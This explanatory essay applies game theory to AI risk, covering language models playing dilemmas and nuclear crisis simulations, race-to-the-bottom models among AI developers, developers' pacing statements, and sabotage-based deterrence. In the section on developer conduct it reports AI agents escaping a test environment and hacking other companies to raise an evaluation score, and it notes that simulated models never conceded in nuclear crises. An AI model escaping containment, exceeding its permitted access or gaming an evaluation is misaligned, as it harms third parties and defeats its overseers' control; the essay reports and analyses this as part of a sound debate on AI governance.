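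*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports a later experiment on bargaining with a rising power. There was less fighting when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself to a future offer. Fearon's theory of commitment problems predicts both effects.

### Different players in the same situation

Language models allow the opposite experiment, in which the situation stays the same and the decision maker changes completely. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about high-stakes choices, such as whether a defence minister should limit autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them. Each scenario had the payoffs of a standard game. Every model played both sides, and the researchers recorded how often the pair of choices gave the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that pair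 was joint restraint.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of good outcomes ranged from 2 to 98 per cent depending on which model made the decisions. Some models behaved very differently from one game to another, while others changed little. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma but usually cooperated in the Stag Hunt, as a trusting and self-interested player would. Claude Opus 4.5 showed restraint in most scenarios of all three games.

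These differences could come from the models' aims as well as their reasoning. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas on average. In the reasoning they wrote before choosing, four models mentioned collective welfare more often when the outcome was good, and maximising their own payoff more often when it was bad. A model that gives weight to both sides' welfare is not really in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the scenario gives it those payoffs. The structural argument holds the players' aims fixed, so a change of aims does not refute it. But the results suggest that choosing decision makers with different aims can remove the danger.

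Changing the decision maker on one side may not be enough. When different models played each other, good outcomes were 6 percentage points less common on average, and the most cooperative models took most of the losses. The researchers also changed the game for six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator who recommended a choice to each side raised the share of good outcomes from 62 to 93 per cent. But in Chicken, telling the models about a binding agreement raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, because models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight.

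Longer games also gave mixed results. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale that the models did not see, with the first use of nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000.

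In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat of all-out nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going above 125, the level of nuclear signalling. Payne concluded from such contrasts that the players' characteristics mattered more than structural incentives.

But deadlines also had a large effect. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually peaked at around 175 and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with one, it typically reached 900 and won six of eight. The same model, with the same capabilities, became much more dangerous when the rules made waiting equivalent to defeat. A deadline changes what a player can gain by waiting, so it is part of the structure in the sense that matters here. Payne treats the result as further evidence against structural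 theories, but by these he mainly means theories that explain behaviour by military capabilities.

The simulation is too small to measure how much each factor contributed. Most combinations of models and scenarios occurred only once, and the deadlines came with their own storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the storylines. Chance also played a part. In two of the three cases where a side reached all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme option that a simulated accident then escalated.

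In 329 turns, none of the three models used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unwilling to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

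## Competition to build advanced AI

Companies that build language models compete with one another, and one that falls behind can lose a great deal. The structural claim is that developers who all fear a catastrophe may still move faster than any of them wants, because each expects the others to continue if it slows down.

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named this kind of danger in a 2019 *Lawfare* article, "Thinking About Risks From AI: Accidents, Misuse and Structure". People had mostly divided AI risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which comes from the incentives and surroundings that shape how people build and use AI. Their category is broader than structural danger in the sense used so far, because it also includes pressures that better reasoning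 might overcome.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) as the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI. In that model, each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care builds advanced AI first. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets nothing.

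Suppose two teams care only about being first, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chose a care level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by choosing anything below 0.2, and would prefer a small chance of a safe win to certain defeat. The leader is secure only if it cuts its care to 0.3, because its rival then can't get ahead even by taking no care. The winning AI then has a 30 per cent chance of being safe. With a lead of 0.05, the chance would be 5 per cent. Both teams would do better to toss a coin to decide who goes first and then take full care, which would give each a 50 per cent chance of a safe win.

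Knowing the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and that every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A small cut in care then improves a team's odds of winning only slightly, and in equilibrium both teams choose a care level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, a small cut in care can decide the race. The winner's care then equals its lead, which averages one third, so the chance of a safe outcome falls from 50 to 33 per cent. Less hostility would raise both figures, to 100 and 58 per cent if each team valued a rival's safe win half as much as its own.

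The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Later models relax this assumption or cover other stages of the competition, and their results differ on whether fear of disaster can slow the race.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the bleakest answer. The model concerns the last step of a race between two powers to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the AI is safe and the first mover takes a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side *D*. If the winner takes everything, the two sides can expect

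first: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Going first is better than going second whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose that *I* is 1, *D* is 10 and the AI has an even chance of being safe. Each side would rather go first than second once the prize is worth more than 2. But going first does not break even until the prize is worth 12, because the first mover has to cover *I* as well as an expected loss of 5 from catastrophe. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 6, the first mover expects to lose 3 and the second expects to lose 5, so each side would deploy to stop the other from deploying first. Neither would lose anything if neither deployed. If *D* were 100, the region would run from 2 to 102.

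The pressure increases if each side thinks it is the more careful one. If a side believes that its own AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent, it will deploy once the prize is worth 1 instead of 2. If it puts the rival's chance at 40 per cent, it will deploy for any prize. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their part in the race by claiming to be safer or better-intentioned than their rivals. Because the premium grows with *D*, a limited disaster that made everyone more afraid could speed up the race.

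In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to survive if its rival holds back too, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one side waits, its rival will deploy at the same level of risk. Tan defends this as a description of a race already under way. But if each side would wait for as long as the other did, waiting would be worth 0 in the example and deploying would be worth −3. That would make the situation a Stag Hunt, and the suicide region would describe what happens once the two sides have lost confidence in each other. Tan reports that in a 2025 RAND Corporation model, where the players choose before the race begins, cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

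### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues also found that restraint is possible. Their model has two states developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant field. Each state can race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of what it builds, or pause to make its AI as safe as possible, which removes the risk. One state eventually wins whether they race or pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses is more likely to be first. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0. Losing control is worth −*C* to both states.

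The 15 per cent figure is an estimate drawn from surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control.

Suppose the two states are equally advanced. In one of the cases Roussel and colleagues plotted, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time. Their formulas then give these payoffs to a state:

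| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag Hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

*C* measures how bad a state thinks losing control would be, relative to how good winning would be. If *C* is above about 1.6, the state should pause if it trusts its rival to pause. If *C* is above about 8.9, it should pause whatever its rival does.

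A clear lead makes the leader more willing to pause but still tempts its rival to race. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. If *C* is above about 1.4, that state should pause whatever its rival does. The rival has little chance of winning at an equal pace, so it will keep racing in the hope of overtaking as long as *C* is below about 3.6. Above that level, both pause.

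Doubt about whether extra speed will win the race also helps. When the states are level, doubling this doubt lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they once did. They cite the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024, and a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against victory. Some official language suggests otherwise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that the American government's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

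### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed of AI development. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits may strike at any moment. The hazard is the likelihood per year of that disaster. A firm is racing when it develops at full speed and pacing when it advances only as fast as safety research does.

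Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Suppose that a year of full-speed progress adds 10 per cent to a firm's own profits and takes 4 per cent from its rival's. If both race, their profits grow by 6 per cent a year. If safety research moves at half of full speed and both firms pace, profits grow by 3 per cent. Write *r* for the rate at which the firms discount future profits and *λ* for the hazard, and suppose the hazard is constant beyond the safe limit. For firms that start level with each other and with safety research, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

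joint racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − 0.06)

joint pacing: 1/(*r* − 0.03).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if *r* − 0.03 is no larger than *r* + *λ* − 0.06. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

*λ* ≥ 0.03.

Pacing reduces the firms' growth by three percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it removes a hazard of at least 3 per cent a year.

But racing can remain an equilibrium above that level. If a firm is slightly ahead and exactly at the safe limit, and its rival always races, slowing to the pace of safety research removes the hazard until the rival catches up. The firm also gives up five percentage points of growth, half of the ten that its own progress brings, while its rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. Slowing down costs 5 per cent a year when one firm does it alone and 3 per cent when both do, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes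 0.05. A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow down, because the rival would go beyond the safe limit anyway.

In general, if *a* is the growth that a firm gets from its own progress at full speed, *b* is what it loses to its rival's, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, pacing is an equilibrium when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), and racing is one when *λ* is at most (1 − *g*)*a*. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, the example gives:

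| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Chance of disaster within 10 years if both race | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 18% | Racing only |
| 0.04 | 14.3 | 12.5 | 33% | Both |
| 0.06 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 45% | Pacing only |

The middle row has the logic of a Stag Hunt. In the top row, both firms prefer racing to pacing, so they have not failed by their own standards. Other people would bear an 18 per cent chance of disaster in ten years, and the firms do not count those people's losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that did count them would be more willing to pace. A critic who blames the firms' aims therefore has a stronger case when the hazard is low, while the structural explanation fits better when it is moderate.

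Faster safety research reduces the growth that firms give up through restraint. If safety research advanced at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two limits would fall to 0.015 and 0.025. Restraint also has to begin early. At a hazard of 0.04, firms already beyond the safe limit will stop and wait for safety research only if it can catch up within about two years. If it would take longer, both firms do better to keep racing, because they would lose growth while waiting and still face the danger from their existing systems.

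These results differ from Tan's mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a player can achieve by holding back. In the models behind them, a leading firm can lower the risk by slowing down, and it can speed up again if its rival does not follow. In Tan's model, a player cannot lower the risk by waiting, because its rival deploys anyway.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing lasts only if each firm expects that speeding up will prompt its rival to respond, and a rival can respond only to progress it can see. Developers often have more advanced systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh modelled this as a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that it keeps after its rival finds out and starts racing too. A longer delay allows a larger lead,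 which makes secret racing more tempting.

With the same numbers as before, two firms facing a hazard of 0.04 can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about nine years. At a hazard of 0.031, which is barely enough to make pacing worthwhile, the limit is about nine months. Both limits assume 6 per cent growth, which is slow for this industry. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, the limits would be about eleven months and less than four weeks. If the delay exceeds the limit, the firms are in much the same position as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

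Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing about a rival's progress can be dangerous, whereas here it helps. The two results are compatible. If teams choose their level of safety only once, they can work out how much safety they have to give up when they know the race is close. But if they can keep adjusting, they can respond when they see a rival cheat, which makes cheating less attractive. Tan suggests that both effects could occur in the same race. Reliable monitoring would calm the players while AGI was far off, but a side that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

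### What developers say and do

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers described their own position in similar terms in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day and 1,386 by mid-September. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

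According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask for a halt. Their statement says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a Stag Hunt. Which game it is depends, as with the Seistan railway, on whether a developer would still want to race if it were sure its rivals would slow down.

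Their leaders' public statements suggest that it would not. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest". On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down when safeguards could not keep up. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Amodei had also proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too. A player in a Stag Hunt would match a rival's restraint in this way.

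Developers lose nothing by making these statements, however, and a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma would make them too. A developer also gives up much less by matching an offer to admit evaluators than by matching a slowdown. OpenAI described the need to pace AI as a future one. In a comment on the July statement, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it wrote that "at some point" AI might advance so fast that the world would have to pace it.

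Developers' conduct is better evidence, but it is mixed. Tan treats OpenAI's decision in May 2024 to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI, as a sign that competition was eroding safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI never gave the team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". These events fit the structural account, but they would also fit a company whose leaders thought the risks were smaller than their safety staff did.

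Other decisions show that a developer can hold back alone, at least for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on an evaluation. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI stopped training its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before giving a limited group of users access. In September OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

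A two-week pause sets a developer back much less than a year at half speed, so these cases refute only the strictest version of the claim that no developer can slow down alone. A developer that withholds a model may not have slowed down. Withholding the model may protect the public from misuse, but it also widens the gap between what the developer has built and what its rivals can see, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Unreleased systems are also not always harmless, contrary to an assumption in Fudenberg and Koh's model. According to thezvi, the system that broke into other companies in July was an internal one.

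If the developers' leaders mean what they say, their situation is closest to the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both racing and pacing can last. But outsiders cannot observe the payoffs. Antitrust law is one practical obstacle to pacing. Amodei asked for exemptions because the law might prevent competitors from agreeing to slow down, while Altman thought much of the work could begin without exemptions.

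### Reasons to doubt the account

One objection is that the danger is too small to justify slowing down. In Tan's example, if the chance of safe AI were 99 per cent instead of 50, going first would break even at a prize of 1.11 and become better than going second at 1.01, so the suicide region would almost vanish. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* examined the reasoning behind the July statement. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but described the size of the resulting speed-up in AI and the risks as less well understood. It still recommended some preparation, partly because the possible harm is serious. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know the hazard, but weaker against having the means to slow down in case the hazard proves high.

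Developers may also disagree about the danger, and one sceptic can be enough to keep a race going. Suppose that in Roussel and colleagues' example one state rates the harm from losing control at 1 and the other rates it at 5. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would pause if it trusted its rival to pause too, but because the rival is sure to race, its expected payoff is −0.33 from racing and −0.43 from pausing, so it races. If neither state knows what the other believes, even a modest chance of facing a sceptic may push a worried state to race, much as private doubts drive Baliga and Sjöström's arms race.

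Beliefs can change as the technology does. Amodei said that slowing down had not made much sense to him in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2026 he considered the situation "totally different".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first country to control AGI could dominate all the others, as supporters of racing often assume. The advantage might depend on being far ahead, and a lead could be hard to keep. Spies could steal a leading model, competitors could learn from its outputs, and a frightened rival might resort to sabotage. Very rapid progress might create a larger lead, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI.

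They illustrate their case by changing the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At first, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the value of joint racing to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate. Joint restraint is now an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back (both give 3) and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so a side with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on agreements or threats that make racing alone less attractive.

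Narrowing the gap between winning and losing matters more in some models than in others. If a safe loss is worth half as much as a win in Roussel and colleagues' example, the thresholds at which the game changes fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.9. In Tan's example, giving the second mover a fifth of the prize only shifts the suicide region, to between about 3.3 and 15. The region disappears when the second mover's share reaches about 45 per cent.

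It is also unclear whether countries are racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the United States and China were not yet racing to AGI, citing a study that found little evidence of such an effort by China. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes how government, military and technology industry bodies turned the idea of an AI race with China from an occasional talking point into established policy. If American leaders race against a rival that is not racing, they do so because of a false belief, not because of the structure of the situation. But acting on that belief can make it true by giving the rival a reason to race.

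Calls for restraint may also serve the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and he doubts the industry should police itself. Other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

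A related dispute concerns open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Supporters of these models published a letter defending the practice of building on existing technology, and Anthropic did not sign it. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on such models. He reports that it did call for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Such a crackdown might reduce misuse, and it would also make it harder for rivals to catch up with the leading companies.

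Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a way to tell self-serving restraint from the kind that reduces danger. In their pacing equilibrium, a leader at the safe limit gives up its lead for safety, slowing down while its rival catches up at full speed. A rule that held every company to the same speed from today would keep the leader in front, so supporting it is weaker evidence that the leader puts safety above winning.

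## Deterrence between rivals in AI

A country that falls behind in a race to superintelligence could also try to stop the leader by force. The race models described so far, including the one by Roussel and colleagues, leave out this option.

The laggard would rather fight now than bargain later from a much weaker position, which is the motive behind any preventive war. Superintelligence might bring an unusually large shift in power. People who take this danger seriously expect superintelligence to give the first country that controls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead great enough to overpower every rival, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

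Such a promise would be hard to make binding. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the United States as the leader and China as the laggard. International pressure normally gives a government some reason to keep its word, but it would not work on a country that no longer had to fear anyone. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor without that rule, but doubts that the country would accept such a strict limit. The United States might still choose restraint, since it could lose trade or even a few cities by crushing China, but China would have to rely on that choice.

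Even a perfectly trustworthy leader might lose control of its AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its rivals. A state could therefore have reason to attack a project whose owner it did not fear.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the simplest version of the contest as a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry less stable.

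### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that this willingness to attack could help keep the peace. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their account, states can see when a rival's AI project is becoming dangerous and can disable it. Because the rival believes that they would, it holds back, and the two sides can negotiate a slower and safer path.

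The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could devastate the other even after suffering an attack. The two arrangements work quite differently:

| | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **What sets it off** | A nuclear attack | A project that seems about to become dangerous |
| **What it does** | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
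| **What the threatening state needs** | Weapons that survive an attack | A way to reach the rival's project |
| **What the rival may keep** | Its nuclear weapons, if it does not use them | Only AI that others can tolerate |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation reliable. They judge that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks four of them, including clear red lines and clear warning, and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard because MAIM is a form of pre-emption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A state can sabotage a project without first having to survive an attack, and the threat of sabotage can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

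This answers the objections about surviving forces and attribution, but it makes good information more important. A government that plans to pre-empt has to predict what its rival's project will be able to do, rather than recognise an attack, as it would if it planned to retaliate.

### Knowing when to act

Large data centres are easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily judge what happens inside them. Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers might spread their work over many sites or move it underground, and that a rival might misjudge even a project it could see. Delaney, writing alone, is more optimistic about espionage, because American developers probably could not keep their technical progress secret from China. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders might not see the danger even if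 they had accurate reports.

Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems do entirely on their own. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis objected that this process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They answer that it would take months to years in most projections.

If the process is slower, a leader can approach the line in small steps, perhaps automating a little more of its research each month, and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. The July 2026 statement by developers' employees was already about controlling the speed of automated research, so the problem is no longer remote.

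Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could also show a rival where the limits are. But both sides would recognise a cyberattack that blacked out a country, while a research project can become dangerous without any visible change. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that MAIM in its original form does not meet these conditions.

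*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. It also questions whether building AGI would automatically make a country dominant, since the country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. If that is right, the trailing country has more time than the argument for sabotage assumes, though it may not know this.

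### Whether the threat would work

For now, states could probably disrupt a rival's AI project. Frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide, on fragile supply chains and on companies with weak security. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort, which would slow the developer down.

But a state can be able to stop a rival's project and still fail to deter it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 10 and the attempt costs 1. Trying is then worthwhile if the chance of escaping sabotage is above one in ten. A nuclear attacker that suffers retaliation, by contrast, ends up far worse off than if it had done nothing.

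Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack could be useful even against a state determined to continue. Such a state might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack, or spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused all talks and hardened its sites, others would learn something about its intentions. Most of these benefits, however, come from delaying a rival that has not been deterred, and the other states may have to carry out their threats to get them.

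Whether they would do so depends on how much risk of war they will accept. Suppose the laggard thinks there is a probability *q* that the leader's project will let it dominate, and that sabotage would prevent this with probability *s*. Count domination as a loss of 1 and a nuclear war as a loss of *D*. If sabotage starts a war with probability *e*, the laggard should attack only if

*e* < *qs*/(*D* − *q*(1 − *s*)).

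With *q* at 50 per cent and *s* at 60 per cent, a government that thinks nuclear war is 20 times as bad as domination should accept a risk of up to about 1.5 per cent. If it thinks war is only twice as bad, it should accept up to about 17 per cent. If it also doubts the promise of superintelligence and puts *q* at 10 per cent, the limit falls to about 3 per cent. A leader threatened with sabotage has to guess all these numbers.

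The leader can also try to raise *e*. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a severe cyberattack. They describe an alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would commit itself to massive retaliation, harden its data centres and make its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The contest would then be a game of Chicken, in which China might commit itself to sabotage and the United States to retaliation before either noticed the other's commitment.

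Delaney roughly estimated a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that, if so, it will take action that delays American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will then back down. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that events will unfold as MAIM describes. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. On these numbers, the dangerous outcome is not much less likely than the intended one, though it need not mean nuclear war and the estimates are one researcher's judgement.

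Some people close to government seem to be thinking along these lines. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the study, said that the options examined should include military strikes on Chinese data centres. The arms analyst William Hartung replied that attacking data centres over what they might do in future would risk war between two nuclear powers. Most discussions of MAIM assume that the laggard will attack the leader, but Stokes was considering what the present leader should do if it feared being overtaken. A country may therefore have to fear sabotage whether it is ahead or catching up.

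In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. This showed that a state will attack such sites during a conflict, but not that it would start a conflict to stop an AI project. Diplomacy between the United States and China has meanwhile been friendlier. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that the two presidents' meeting in May promoted a relationship of "strategic stability" and helped to make the countries' dealings on AI more practical. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the two governments have announced a return to official talks on AI. Talks could help them explain their red lines, but agreeing to talk does not mean that either accepts the other's right to sabotage its projects.

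### Racing, deterring or cooperating

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. So to judge MAIM fairly, we have to compare it with the alternatives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compared deterrence with racing and with cooperation. They argue that an AI race would itself weaken nuclear deterrence. AI might help a country find its rival's missiles and submarines, or make the rival fear that it could. The rival might then put its forces on a more dangerous alert. Faster military decisions would also leave less time to correct mistakes. They could not determine whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

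Deterrence would buy time for safety research and political agreements, but it is expected to be temporary. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres. Before then, improved security could make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective, leaving missiles as a state's only means of stopping its rival.

This creates a security dilemma. A developer has good reasons to protect its systems from thieves and terrorists, but the same protection makes it harder for a rival government to stop the project and can look like preparation to seek dominance. Delaney suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and want data centres built in remote places, away from important military and civilian sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who would rather the United States won the race should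 want the data centres hardened.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation, which they think requires both verification and enforcement. Verification lets each state check whether the others are complying, and enforcement changes the payoffs by punishing cheating. They mention severe economic sanctions but admit that few concrete proposals are strong enough to stop a state that expects a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by security and technology experts, likewise concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI.

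### A treaty backed by threats to data centres

The most detailed proposal for enforcement is *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races problem, co-wrote it. Its scenario, Plan A, is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing chips, and put them in data centres that both can inspect. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*,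 objects that the scenario has the inspection systems working worldwide in about three years, although many of them do not exist yet. The two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes.

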